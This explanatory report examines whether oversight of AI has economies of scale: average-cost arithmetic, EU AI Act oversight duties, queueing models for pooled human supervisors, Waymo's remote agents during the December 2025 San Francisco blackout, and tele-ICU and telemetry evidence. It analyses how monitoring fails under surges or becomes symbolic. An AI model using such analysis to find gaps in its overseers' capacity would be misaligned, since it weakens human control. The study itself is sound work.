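# Economies of scale in AI governance, and whether oversight concentrates AI capability

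## What does it mean for oversight of AI to have economies of scale?

Oversight of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means watching what the system does and being able to correct it, stop it or refuse its output. This costs money because people must build monitoring software, test new versions, read logs and decide what to do when a result looks wrong. Some of these costs stay the same whether the system handles a thousand tasks or a billion, so an organisation with more tasks may pay less to oversee each one. Economists call this an economy of scale, which Saylor Academy's textbook chapter *10.2 Economies of Scale and Scope* defines as a fall in total average cost as the number of units produced rises.

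Economies of scale in oversight matter for AI governance, meaning the laws, company practices and public bodies that steer how people build and use AI. If large organisations pay far less per task for oversight, rules that require it may favour them, and AI capability may end up with fewer companies. The same economies could instead let one good team protect many users cheaply. Evidence about costs alone cannot settle which will happen, because the outcome also depends on the quality of the checking and on how markets work.

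### Who carries out oversight

Developers train AI models, usually test them before release, and may monitor their use afterwards. A deployer, such as a hospital or a bank, uses a model in its own work or product, and its staff see what the system does in real cases. Third-party evaluators are outside organisations that test a developer's models or audit its practices. Governments write the rules, inspect and impose penalties.

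The European Union's AI Act, a general law on AI that entered into force in 2024, places duties on developers and deployers. It also requires some high-risk systems to be assessed by a "notified body", an independent assessor approved by public authorities. According to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, the European Commission alone supervises general-purpose models (those that can do many different tasks, like large language models), while national authorities supervise most deployers.

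In human oversight, a person makes, or can make, the deciding judgement. In automated oversight, software does the checking, often another AI model. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a working definition of human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it, often with the work spread across several people or organisations. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe, so a team that approves thousands of outputs at low cost but prevents no harm is not effective.

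The same paper separates three layers of oversight. In the real-time layer, a radiologist corrects an error in one patient's AI-written report. In the systemic layer, a designer monitors the tool's performance across many patients and retrains it when accuracy drifts. In the compliance layer, an officer enforces legal and contractual obligations. The costs of these layers probably grow at different rates as the number of reports increases. The radiologist spends time on every report, so ten times as many reports take roughly ten times as many hours. The designer looks at pooled statistics, so the same increase may add almost no work.

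### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The Act's requirements for human oversight sit mainly in two articles, which apply to "high-risk" systems such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 14 concerns design and binds the provider, the company that puts the system on the market (often, though not always, the developer of the underlying model). The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards in, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The people who hold the oversight role must be able to:

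- understand the system's limits and notice anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to lean too heavily on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse a result;
- halt the system safely, by a stop button or something similar.

Deployers of remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this extra rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

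*Article 26*, as published on the European Commission's site, requires a deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, suspend use if there is reason to think the system presents a risk, and report serious incidents.

The costs of these duties scale differently. A provider designs the stop button once and can spread the expense over every customer. Each deployer has to find and train its own overseers, and the two-person check takes up two people's time for every match. But neither article limits how many systems one person may oversee, and Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. That seems to leave room for pooled oversight, in which one team, tool or body oversees many systems or serves many organisations.

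Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act do not apply yet, so any figure for the cost of complying with them is a forecast. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, credit, education and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Legislators moved the dates back partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and that one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed and do not depend on the remaining standards.

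### The average cost of a check

The arithmetic of scale is short. Economists divide costs into fixed costs, which do not change with volume, and variable costs, which do. Average cost is the sum of the two divided by output, as INOMICS's *Economics Terms A-Z* sets out. Let F be the fixed cost of oversight per year, v the extra cost of overseeing one more task, and n the number of tasks in the year. Total cost is F + vn, and dividing by n gives:

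average cost per task = F/n + v

In an invented but plausible case, an organisation spends F = $5 million a year on monitoring software and the engineers who maintain it, and each task's automated check costs v = $0.01 in computing. At 10 million tasks a year, the fixed cost is $0.50 per task and the total is $0.51. At 1 billion tasks, the fixed cost falls to $0.005 per task and the total to $0.015. The larger operation handles a hundred times as many tasks on less than three times the budget ($15 million against $5.1 million).

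In the last column of the table, the fixed cost is the same, but a person spends a few minutes on each task, at a cost of $2 each time.

| Tasks a year | Fixed cost per task | Total per task, automated check at $0.01 | Total per task, human check at $2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $0.50 | $0.51 | $2.50 |
| 100 million | $0.05 | $0.06 | $2.05 |
| 500 million | $0.01 | $0.02 | $2.01 |
| 1 billion | $0.005 | $0.015 | $2.005 |
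| 10 billion | $0.0005 | $0.0105 | $2.0005 |

Growth from 10 million to 1 billion tasks cuts the unit cost by 97% with the automated check, but by only about 20% when a person checks every task. The economy of scale therefore depends on how much of the cost is fixed, and a law that requires a human decision in each case removes most of it. Once n reaches F/v, which is 500 million tasks for the automated check, the fixed and variable parts of the unit cost are equal, and further growth can at most halve it.

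The formula also overstates economies of scale by treating all tasks as alike. Suppose the billion tasks come from 1,000 different systems, and each system needs $100,000 of set-up before anyone can oversee it properly. That adds $100 million, or ten cents a task, which raises the unit cost from 1.5 cents to 11.5. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), a paper on how AI may change firms and markets, separates economies of scale from economies of scope, which are savings from doing different kinds of work together. A team that oversees both a hiring tool and a scan reader needs economies of scope, which it will get only if the two jobs share enough tools and skills.

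Under the formula, average cost also keeps falling forever, though by less and less. The encyclopedia article *Economies of Scale* describes factories whose unit costs fall only until they reach a critical size. Oversight may well have a critical size too, since a very large team needs managers, hand-overs and rules about who deals with which alarm.

### Three claims

Discussions of scale and oversight tend to run three claims together:

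- **Cost:** oversight is cheaper per task at scale.
- **Effectiveness:** oversight is as effective at scale as it is in small operations.
- **Concentration:** the cheapness of oversight at scale moves AI capability into fewer hands.

Scale can lower the cost of each check without making oversight effective, since a check that costs 1.5 cents may catch nothing. According to Gaube and colleagues, an overseer needs the relevant information, the ability to notice and interpret it, the authority and skill to act, and an intervention that is feasible at that moment. Scale can help with the information, because some faults, such as unfair treatment of one group of patients, show up only in data from many cases. It can also make oversight worse, because people are bad at long stretches of passive monitoring, and targets that reward quick acceptance of AI outputs discourage careful review. Oversight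 can then become symbolic, and the illusion of control may be worse than an acknowledged gap in oversight. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), a paper on the political economy of responsible AI, notes that outside auditors can come under the influence of those they audit, which leaves oversight less effective than before.

A loss of quality can outweigh a very large saving. If 100 organisations with 10 million tasks each ran oversight separately, they would spend $510 million a year at the rates above. Together they would spend $15 million, saving $495 million. If one task in 10,000 goes harmfully wrong, there would be 100,000 harmful cases. Separate teams that catch 95% of them would miss 5,000, while a pooled team that catches 80% would miss 20,000. The saving is $33,000 for each additional miss, which would justify pooling if the typical harm were a misrouted parcel but not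 if it were a missed brain haemorrhage.

Oversight can also be cheap and good at scale without concentrating capability. If the 100 organisations in the example are rival developers sharing one monitoring service, each pays 1.5 cents a task, the same as a large developer with a billion tasks of its own, and none gains an advantage over the others. Falling average costs concentrate capability only if small developers cannot share or buy the service on similar terms, the law applies to them (it may not if it has a size threshold), and the cost gap is large relative to the price of the product. A cost of 50 cents a task is ruinous for a chatbot that earns a cent per answer but trivial for a medical report that sells for $50.

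Arguments about regulation often skip these steps. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), a proposal for tradable limits on AI's resource use, cites an estimate that companies in the EU spend up to $35,000 a year on complying with the AI Act, excluding certification, and then immediately claims that start-ups face large barriers to entry. The estimate dates from 2025, so it cannot be based on experience with the Act's high-risk duties. Even if accurate, it supports only the claim about cost. If the whole sum is fixed, a firm with 1,000 tasks a year pays $35 a task, while a firm with a million pays 3.5 cents. Whether that keeps the small firm out of the market depends on what it earns and whether it can share the expense. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* is more careful and says only that compliance costs *can* reinforce concentration.

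A later claim can also be true when an earlier one is false. If the law rewards paperwork that only a big compliance department can produce at low unit cost, oversight could be cheap for large firms and drive small firms out without providing any protection. Capability could gather in a few companies for reasons unrelated to oversight, such as the high upfront cost of training, which *AI and the Economy* (2026) argues already favours large firms.

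### Concentrated oversight and concentrated capability

Concentration is the degree to which a few organisations hold most of a market, a capability or a function such as oversight. Oversight and the capability to build advanced AI can both be concentrated, or only one of them, or neither.

*One overseer, many developers.* The European Commission, for example, supervises every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, and it is the only body that does so. This arrangement spreads the fixed cost of expertise across many developers without affecting competition between them. But it is vulnerable to common-cause failure, in which one fault disables many checks at once. If the Commission's test can't detect a dangerous behaviour, that behaviour could go unnoticed in any developer's model.

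When there are few developers and only one overseer, the overseer may also be a developer. For example, a company could train the diagnostic model most hospitals use and also run the only service that monitors it. The company would then have a commercial reason to find nothing wrong, and hospitals would have nowhere else to go for a second opinion.

Oversight can be spread across many organisations even when a few developers supply the AI. For example, hundreds of hospitals might buy the same scan-reading tool from one supplier, and each might appoint its own senior radiologist to check the results. Article 26 of the EU AI Act tends to produce this arrangement because it makes every deployer responsible for oversight. Each hospital pays separately for staff and training, but a flaw in the tool would have to get past hundreds of independent radiologists to go unnoticed.

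Oversight and capability can both be dispersed, as when small firms download open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run, then adapt them and monitor the results themselves. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) favours dispersed oversight. It argues that people in many roles should be able to oversee AI, without needing identical expertise, and expects human judgement to outlast any generation of technology. This is an argument about what would be desirable, and it leaves open who would pay for skills that a central team could provide once. Capability may disperse regardless. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) presents a model in which returns to ever larger training runs diminish, so the biggest systems' lead shrinks and developers with little computing power come close to the frontier. Governments that wanted to limit access to powerful models would then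 need far more monitoring capacity, or something other than large training runs to monitor.

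## How many AI systems can one shared team of people supervise?

Having a person check every AI output costs about the same per check at any scale, as in the $2 example above. But many overseers step in only when a system runs into trouble, so their employer also pays for the time they spend waiting. One large team spends a smaller share of its time waiting than several small teams do, so pooling human oversight creates an economy of scale. Robotaxis (self-driving taxis) are a useful example because small remote teams already answer requests from thousands of them.

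### Why a pool needs fewer people

Suppose a set of AI systems sends requests for help to a team of people, whom call centres and robotaxi companies call agents. The average load, R, is the number of requests per minute multiplied by the minutes each one takes. Eight requests a minute at 30 seconds each give R = 4, meaning that on average four agents are busy at once. A team of exactly four would soon fall behind, because requests arrive unevenly. The usual rule of thumb adds a margin:

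agents needed ≈ R + β√R

The manager chooses β, and a higher value means shorter waits. The Danish engineer A. K. Erlang described the rule in 1924, after the Copenhagen Telephone Company had used it for about a decade. In the numerical experiments of *Dimensioning Large Call Centers*, a refined version of the rule gave the best staffing level or missed it by one agent, for both very small and very large teams.

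The square root appears because, when requests arrive independently, the number in progress typically varies by about √R around its average. A load of 4 varies by about 2, and a load of 40 by only about 6.3, because a busy spell in one place usually coincides with a quiet one elsewhere. With β = 1, a centre with a load of 4 needs 6 agents, so ten such centres need 60, while one centre with the combined load of 40 needs 47.

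The pool also answers requests faster. In the standard queueing model, with 30-second requests, about 28% of requests to a centre of six have to wait, and the average wait across all requests is a little over four seconds. In the pool of 47, about 20% have to wait, and the average is under one second.

| Average load R | Agents needed (β = 1) | Agents per unit of load | Time each agent is busy |
|---|---|---|---|
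| 4 | 6 | 1.50 | 67% |
| 40 | 47 | 1.18 | 85% |
| 400 | 420 | 1.05 | 95% |
| 4,000 | 4,064 | 1.02 | 98% |

Most of the saving comes while the load is still small. Growing from a load of 4 to 40 cuts the staff needed per unit of load by 22%, and the next tenfold growth cuts it by only 11%. A very large company therefore has little staffing advantage over a medium-sized one, though both have a clear advantage over a newcomer. The bottom rows also understate the staff a real team would need, because few people could stay careful while busy for 98% of a shift.

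### What the formula takes for granted

The rule assumes that requests are independent, that any agent can handle any request, and that the systems recognise when they need help and can wait safely until it comes.

Specialisation weakens the second assumption, though often not by much. If a load of 40 consists of 30 units of routine work and 10 that need a specialist, the company needs 36 agents for the routine work and 14 specialists, a total of 50 instead of 47. Four separate specialisms with a load of 10 each would need 56.

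The third assumption matters more for safety. Agents who only answer requests see just the cases that the system flags, and a system that is confidently wrong sends no request. Flagged cases can go wrong too. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on how seven American companies use remote staff, cites a National Transportation Safety Board investigation. The investigation found that a robotaxi had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent.

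Whether a system can wait safely depends on what it does. A coding assistant can usually wait overnight for someone to approve a change. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, told Markey that a lorry should carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if its request goes unanswered. A driverless taxi that stops in the middle of a junction may keep its passenger safe but block an ambulance behind it.

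### How many systems one person can handle

Robotics researchers have approached the same problem from the side of the single operator. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, give that name to the number of robots one person can operate at once. The formula in Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, uses two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after a person last attended to it, and interaction time is how long the person needs to get it going again:

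fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a robot runs for ten minutes and then needs one minute of help, one operator can handle 11 robots, provided their requests never overlap. A fleet of 440 would then keep 40 operators fully busy. Because real requests do overlap, the fleet needs 47 operators under the staffing rule, or about one for every nine robots.

Interaction time also tends to rise as an operator takes on more robots. According to Olsen and Goodrich, this is because human working memory is small, and the operator has to choose which robot to help next and then work out what is happening around it. An operator who switches to a robot's front camera, for instance, still has to find out what is beside and behind it. They suspect that this loss of situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on) limits fan-out more than anything else, however capable the robots are.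 If handling 11 robots raises the interaction time from 60 to 90 seconds, fan-out drops below eight. People who monitor many patients or aircraft from one room face a similar problem.

Software can choose the next robot for the operator, but a poor choice makes matters worse. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a security guard whose screen shows whichever camera detects the most movement, so that in a windstorm the guard watches trees. *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues, 2010) adds that the formula assumes ideal conditions, in which the operator serves robots in sequence and ignores false alarms.

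High fan-out does not show that oversight is good either. A designer can raise fan-out by making the robots slower, since a slow robot takes longer to reach its next obstacle.

### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

Waymo runs robotaxis in several American cities. According to its *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. The fleet was giving more than 400,000 rides a week, so if 70 agents are on duty around the clock, each ride gets less than two minutes of an agent's time, including idle time. Keeping 70 agents on duty day and night takes a total workforce of about 300 people who each work 40 hours a week.

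The ratio is high partly because the agents do not watch the cars. Waymo explains in its letter to Markey that a car sends a request when it encounters an ambiguous situation, and software passes the request to a free agent with the right certification. The agent may confirm that the cabin is empty or suggest a path around an obstacle, usually within seconds, and is then free to take another request. The car does not have to follow the advice, and it resolves most requests itself before an agent answers. A more senior team, based only in the United States, handles collisions, police and towing. About half of all the agents work in the Philippines.

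This human oversight is limited, because a person sees only the cases that the software selects, and in many of them the software makes the final decision. The human agent has more control when a car stops and waits for an answer, as some do at traffic lights that have lost power.

Other companies publish much less about staffing. The table draws on the seven companies' letters to Markey from February and March 2026, and on Waymo's own figures.

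| Company | Where the agents work | What they can do | Staffing figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | Advise; a tool to move a stopped car at 2 mph, so far used only in training | About 70 on duty for 3,000 vehicles |
| Tesla | Austin, Palo Alto | Advise; as a last resort, drive at up to 10 mph | None |
| Zoox | Several US centres | Advise | None |
| Motional | Las Vegas | Approve or suggest a path | None |
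| May Mobility | Ann Arbor | Approve or suggest driving choices | "A relatively small number" |
| Nuro | United States | Give limited, structured input | None |
| Aurora (lorries) | Coppell (Texas), Pittsburgh | Advise | None |

The only other ratio is a second-hand figure from China. Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* (2026) reports that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since loosened the rule. Waymo has about 14 times as many vehicles per agent, but this doesn't show that its agents are 14 times more productive, because Waymo chose its own staffing level, while the Chinese figure was a legal minimum that reflected worries about jobs as well as safety. A fair comparison would require knowing how often each company's cars request help, which all seven American companies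 refused to disclose, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) gives its account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but some ask a remote agent for confirmation and wait for the answer. This caused no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm the requests began to far exceed their usual volume, and response times lengthened. Some cars stood at junctions while they waited, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm.

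The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post Waymo published that week. The company attributed the backlog to a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests.

City officials described the evening differently at a hearing on 2 March 2026. According to the county transportation authority's summary, SFCTA (2026), over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and at least 63 had to be retrieved by hand. At least three directly hindered the emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold on Waymo's emergency line. City dispatchers called that line 31 times, according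 to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked him to take the cars off the road.

The figure of 1,500 stalled cars is probably a misreading. Waymo reports 1,593 *stops* of two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, but only 829 of its vehicles drove there during those hours. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. After more than 96% of the stops, the cars resumed driving on their own. That leaves about 60 retrievals, which is close to the city's count. The public had to wait for these numbers because Waymo at first withheld them from the regulator as trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*.

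Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure" because the company could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. He thought the company should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. He added that an earthquake could leave thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads.

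The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor handling of the queue of requests might have made the jams worse. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents may have needed to free particular cars first, which is hard if the software treats each request separately. Waymo later told the city that it had created a triage system.

### Local and general surges

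The blackout broke the assumption that requests are independent. Suppose the load in the staffing example triples in one of the ten regions, from 4 to 12. A lone centre of six agents then has twice the work it can handle, while the pool of 47 faces a load of 48 (36 from the nine calm regions plus 12). If the load triples in all ten regions, the pool faces 120.

The next table shows the queues that result if each request takes 30 seconds, ignoring random fluctuation.

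| Situation | Load | Agents | Requests waiting after 10 minutes | Wait for the next request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone centre, its region triples | 12 | 6 | 120 | 10 minutes |
| Pool, one region of ten triples | 48 | 47 | 20 | 13 seconds |
| Pool, every region triples | 120 | 47 | 1,460 | 16 minutes |

In a real fleet the queue would stop growing only once every car was in it and standing still. Wide pools absorb local shocks very well but fail when demand surges everywhere at once. In such a surge the pool does slightly worse than ten separate centres would, because they would have 60 agents in total for the same load of 120. Pooling cut 13 of those agents, who were part of the reserve.

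The blackout affected only part of one city, but that part held a large share of the fleet that Waymo's pool serves. The 829 vehicles in the area equal about 28% of the fleet of 3,000 that Waymo reported two months later. If Waymo staffed by the rule with β = 1, its 70 agents would normally have a load of about 62, of which the affected cars would account for 17. A rise of about half in those cars' requests would use up all the spare capacity. This is only a rough illustration, because Waymo has not published its real load or its staffing that night, but it suggests that a shock confined to a small area can still overload a shared pool if it affects a large share of the pool's work.

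AI systems are especially prone to surges of this kind because so many of them run the same software. Human taxi drivers would differ in how they handled a dark signal, and few would phone the office. Cars with the same confirmation rule send the same request in the same circumstances. Many copies of one language model could likewise all stop for approval after a faulty update. (The same uniformity can lead automated checkers to share errors.)

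Better technology may even make surges harder to handle, because a company that needs fewer agents on ordinary days has fewer available in an emergency. Waymo says its cars now send fewer requests per mile than they used to, and it expects to adjust staffing as the rate falls further. Suppose improvements cut the normal load in the example from 40 units to 10, so the company needs only 14 agents instead of 47. If a blackout then added 80 units, the smaller team would face 90 units, or more than six per agent. The original team would have faced 120 units, or about 2.6 per agent.

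A company could hire enough people to handle a general surge, but it would be expensive. *Capacity sizing under parameter uncertainty* examines call centres whose managers don't know the underlying load in advance. When that uncertainty outweighs ordinary random fluctuation, staffing resembles the problem of a newspaper seller who must buy copies before knowing how many customers will come. The seller stocks one more copy only if the likely loss from running out exceeds the likely waste. Suppose general surges occupy nine hours a year, about one hour in a thousand, and each staff member costs $40 an hour. An extra person needed only during surges then costs about $40,000 for each useful hour. Covering the full load of 120 would take 73 more people and cost about $26 million a year.

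A company weighing that bill will count its own lost fares and damaged reputation, but it has less reason to count the delayed ambulance, because most of that harm falls on other people. It will therefore tend to keep a smaller reserve than the city would want. Myrna Melgar, a city supervisor, told KQED that Waymo's support was adequate for day-to-day operations but not for disasters. Waymo's director of product management said at the hearing that the company could increase the supply of agents as demand changed, but its representatives would not say how many people it had added for surges.

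### When the cars ask less often

Waymo describes two technical remedies. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase, so managers can act sooner. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context, so they send fewer requests. Waymo says in its blog post that the cars will navigate junctions with dark signals "more decisively".

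The alert makes human oversight quicker, but the second remedy reduces it. Before, a car that was unsure at a dark signal waited for a person to judge that junction. Now a person or software decides once that the region has lost power, and that decision replaces many of those judgements. In Gaube and colleagues' terms, oversight moves from the real-time layer to the systemic layer, where people decide how the whole fleet should behave and review the results afterwards.

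There is a good case for the change. Waymo introduced the confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, and its cars have since driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver. An agent with hundreds of cars in the queue may approve requests without much thought, and the confirmations add very little safety if agents nearly always say yes. Waiting for confirmation also did harm in December.

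On the other hand, the requests came from cars that were unsure, in conditions unlike ordinary driving. During the blackout, police officers directed traffic by hand at some junctions, where treating the signal as a four-way stop would be wrong. A remote agent might notice the officer on one car's camera. If the blackout setting led cars to misread such scenes, they could make the same mistake at every affected junction at once.

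Which argument is stronger depends on how often agents used to reject the car's plan, and how often they were right to. Markey asked Waymo what share of remote sessions led to human input that changed the plan. Waymo treated the figure as a trade secret in its reply, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company has removed a formality or a real safeguard.

A company can also match the load to its staff by running fewer cars. Zoox, a competitor, told Markey that it monitors how busy its agents are in real time. If they are stretched, it reduces the number of robotaxis available, brings in more agents or moves sessions to another centre. Koopman's advice to suspend service early follows the same logic. Taking cars off the road preserves human judgement in the remaining cases, but the company loses fares just when many people need a ride. Letting the cars proceed without human help more often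 costs almost nothing, so companies will probably prefer to do that unless a regulator intervenes.

Missy Cummings of George Mason University said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage showed a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance. A 2024 California law, AB 1777, gave operators until 1 July 2026 to ensure that first responders who call the emergency line can reach a person within 30 seconds. Waymo has opposed a similar standard for passenger support, arguing that staffing levels and response times may vary as fleets grow and cars improve.

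A limit on how long staff can take to answer requests from the cars themselves would push companies to keep more staff in reserve or withdraw cars sooner. Companies could also meet the limit by having the cars send fewer requests, so to protect human oversight, the rule would also have to specify which situations require a person's judgement.

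## What has central monitoring achieved in hospitals, air traffic control and nuclear power?

The staffing formula predicts how long a request will wait for a person, but not how well that person will judge it. Hospitals offer better evidence on quality, because some have moved part of their patient monitoring from many wards to one remote room, and researchers have compared deaths and lengths of stay with and without the change. Air traffic control and nuclear power show what can happen when work moves to another building or to fewer owners.

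### Remote intensive care

Intensivists, doctors who specialise in intensive care, are scarce outside big cities. In a tele-ICU, an intensivist in another building monitors intensive care unit (ICU) patients on screens and advises the bedside staff by video, so one team can serve several hospitals.

In 2011, Craig Lilly and colleagues reported in the medical journal JAMA that a tele-ICU had brought large benefits. They compared 1,529 patients at the University of Massachusetts's hospital before it adopted the system with 4,761 afterwards. According to *Telemedicine with clinical decision support for critical care*, a 2016 review, death rates and lengths of stay both fell. Staff also followed recommended practice more often. For example, the share of eligible patients given protection against blood clots rose from 85% to 99%.

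The TELESCOPE trial, published in JAMA in 2024, found no benefit from adding remote support to usual care in ICUs. Its investigators randomly assigned 30 ICUs in Brazilian public hospitals to usual care with or without this support. According to Critical Care Reviews, a site that appraises medical trials, a remote intensivist led a video round with the local team each weekday, held monthly meetings about the unit's performance and supplied 19 treatment protocols.

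| | Massachusetts (Lilly and colleagues) | Brazil (TELESCOPE) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Before and after | 30 ICUs assigned at random |
| Patients | 6,290 | 15,230 |
| Remote doctors' role | Could treat any patient at any time | Advised on weekday rounds |
| Deaths in hospital, without and with remote care | 13.6% and 11.8% | 40.2% and 41.6% |
| Average ICU stay, without and with remote care | 6.4 and 4.5 days | 7.1 and 8.1 days |
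| Adjusted odds ratio for death in hospital (95% confidence interval) | 0.40 (0.31 to 0.52) | 0.93 (0.78 to 1.12) |

The odds ratio divides the odds of dying with remote care by the odds without it, adjusted for differences between patients. A value below 1 favours remote care. TELESCOPE's interval includes 1, so its data fit a modest benefit, no effect or a small harm. The longer stays in the Brazilian tele-ICUs could also be due to chance.

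Part of the disagreement probably comes from study design. The Massachusetts hospital may have improved for other reasons over the same period. Its raw death rates give an odds ratio of about 0.85, so most of the reported effect comes from the statistical adjustment, and the 2016 review rated the study at high risk of bias. TELESCOPE's interval excludes an effect as large as an odds ratio of 0.40, but it is consistent with the 1.8-percentage-point fall in the raw Massachusetts death rate. A study of eight Veterans Affairs hospitals compared ICUs that adopted remote monitoring with ICUs that did not, over the same years, and found no effect on deaths or length of stay, according to HealthExec's *VA ICU telemedicine intervention has no impact on mortality, length of stay*.

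The remote doctors' authority also varied between studies. A 2009 study by Eric Thomas and colleagues in Houston found no overall improvement, but HospiMedica's *Telemedicine Used to Monitor ICU Patients Not Linked to Survival* (2010) reports that bedside doctors there gave the remote team full authority over only 31% of patients. Thomas said in IEEE Spectrum's *Patients in ICUs Do Better With Telemedicine* that this probably explains why his results differ from Lilly's. Lantry, a critical-care physician, cites a 2021 meta-analysis by Kalvelage and colleagues, which concluded that giving the remote team decision-making authority reduces deaths and shortens stays. But *Telemedicine Intervention Improves ICU Outcomes*, a before-and-after study of one community hospital, found similar gains whether the remote doctors had limited or full authority. ICU deaths there fell from 7.9% to 3.8%.

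Lack of authority can't fully explain the Brazilian result either, because local teams accepted 74% of the 151,723 recommendations they received. The amount of contact may matter more. Rounds took place on 68% of eligible days, which excluded weekends and holidays, so a remote intensivist saw the average patient on just under half of all days. Nobody monitored patients remotely between rounds.

The quality of care before the change could affect the result in either direction. TELESCOPE excluded units that already had daily specialist-led rounds, which left plenty of room for improvement. But a unit short of nurses may be unable to carry out good advice. Adriano Pereira, who co-led the trial, says in ISGlobal's *Large Clinical Trial Calls into Question a Physician-Based Telemedicine Model* (2024) that some units may have lacked the resources or staff to benefit fully. The COVID-19 pandemic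 added to the strain, and nearly three-quarters of the patients arrived after it began. A second trial, TELESCOPE 2, adds remote support from a wider range of professions in 25 ICUs. It was scheduled to run until January 2026, according to its protocol, *Evaluation of the clinical impact of different telemedicine practices*.

*Telemedicine in adult intensive care* (Pscheidl, Benstoem and colleagues, 2025) found 26 controlled studies, of which only three were randomised. None of the three showed fewer ICU deaths with remote care, and one favoured usual care, though the reviewers had very low certainty in these results. *Prolonged Tele-Critical Care Utilization Is Associated With Improved ICU Outcomes* (Nabian, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) covers 193,367 patient stays at 35 Veterans Affairs hospitals and reports better outcomes where tele-ICUs had been running for longer. This may be because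 teams need years to learn to work together, but ICU care may also have improved generally between 2012 and 2020. Philips, which supplies tele-ICU systems, hosts the paper on its website.

All these studies compare local care alone with local care plus a remote team. In the randomised studies, adding the remote team has not reliably helped. None of the studies tests whether a central team can replace local oversight, although most of the saving from pooling would come from doing so.

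### Heart monitors in Cleveland

Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group, replaced much of its local monitoring. Many patients outside intensive care are on telemetry, meaning they wear electrodes that send their heart rhythm to a monitor. Over 90% of the alarms have no immediate clinical relevance, according to Medical Xpress' *Study examines use of off-site monitoring of cardiac telemetry and clinical outcomes* (2016), and busy nurses become desensitised to them. From March 2014, technicians in one off-site room watched the monitors for four hospitals, with up to 48 patients each. That is close to Waymo's 43 vehicles per agent, but the technicians monitor every patient continuously, while Waymo's agents wait for requests.

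Daniel Cantillon and colleagues described the first 13 months of central heart monitoring in JAMA in 2016. Technicians sent 410,534 notifications to 61 nursing units, about 17 per unit per day. Emergency teams attended 3,243 patients, of whom 979 had shown a change in heart rate or rhythm within the previous hour. The technicians gave accurate notice for 772 of these 979 (79%). The other 2,264 emergencies followed no such change, so watching heart rhythms would have given little warning of them.

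Cardiac arrests hardly changed, with 126 in the 13 months before the move and 122 in the 13 months after it. This suggests that the central unit did the job about as well as the wards had, which is a good result for a test of pooling. But the clinic also made doctors give a reason from a standard list before putting a patient on telemetry, which cut the number of monitored patients by an average of 15.5%. The study can't separate the effect of the central room from that of the list.

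Cleveland Clinic's own account, *Centralized Cardiac Telemetry Monitoring Slashes Alarm Fatigue, Saves Lives*, reports that technicians alerted an emergency team directly about 105 patients. Of these, 27 went into cardiac arrest, and staff restored circulation in 25 (93%). The account compares this with a national survival rate of about 24%. That comparison overstates the unit's advantage, because the emergency teams had advance warning and restored circulation is a lower bar than survival.

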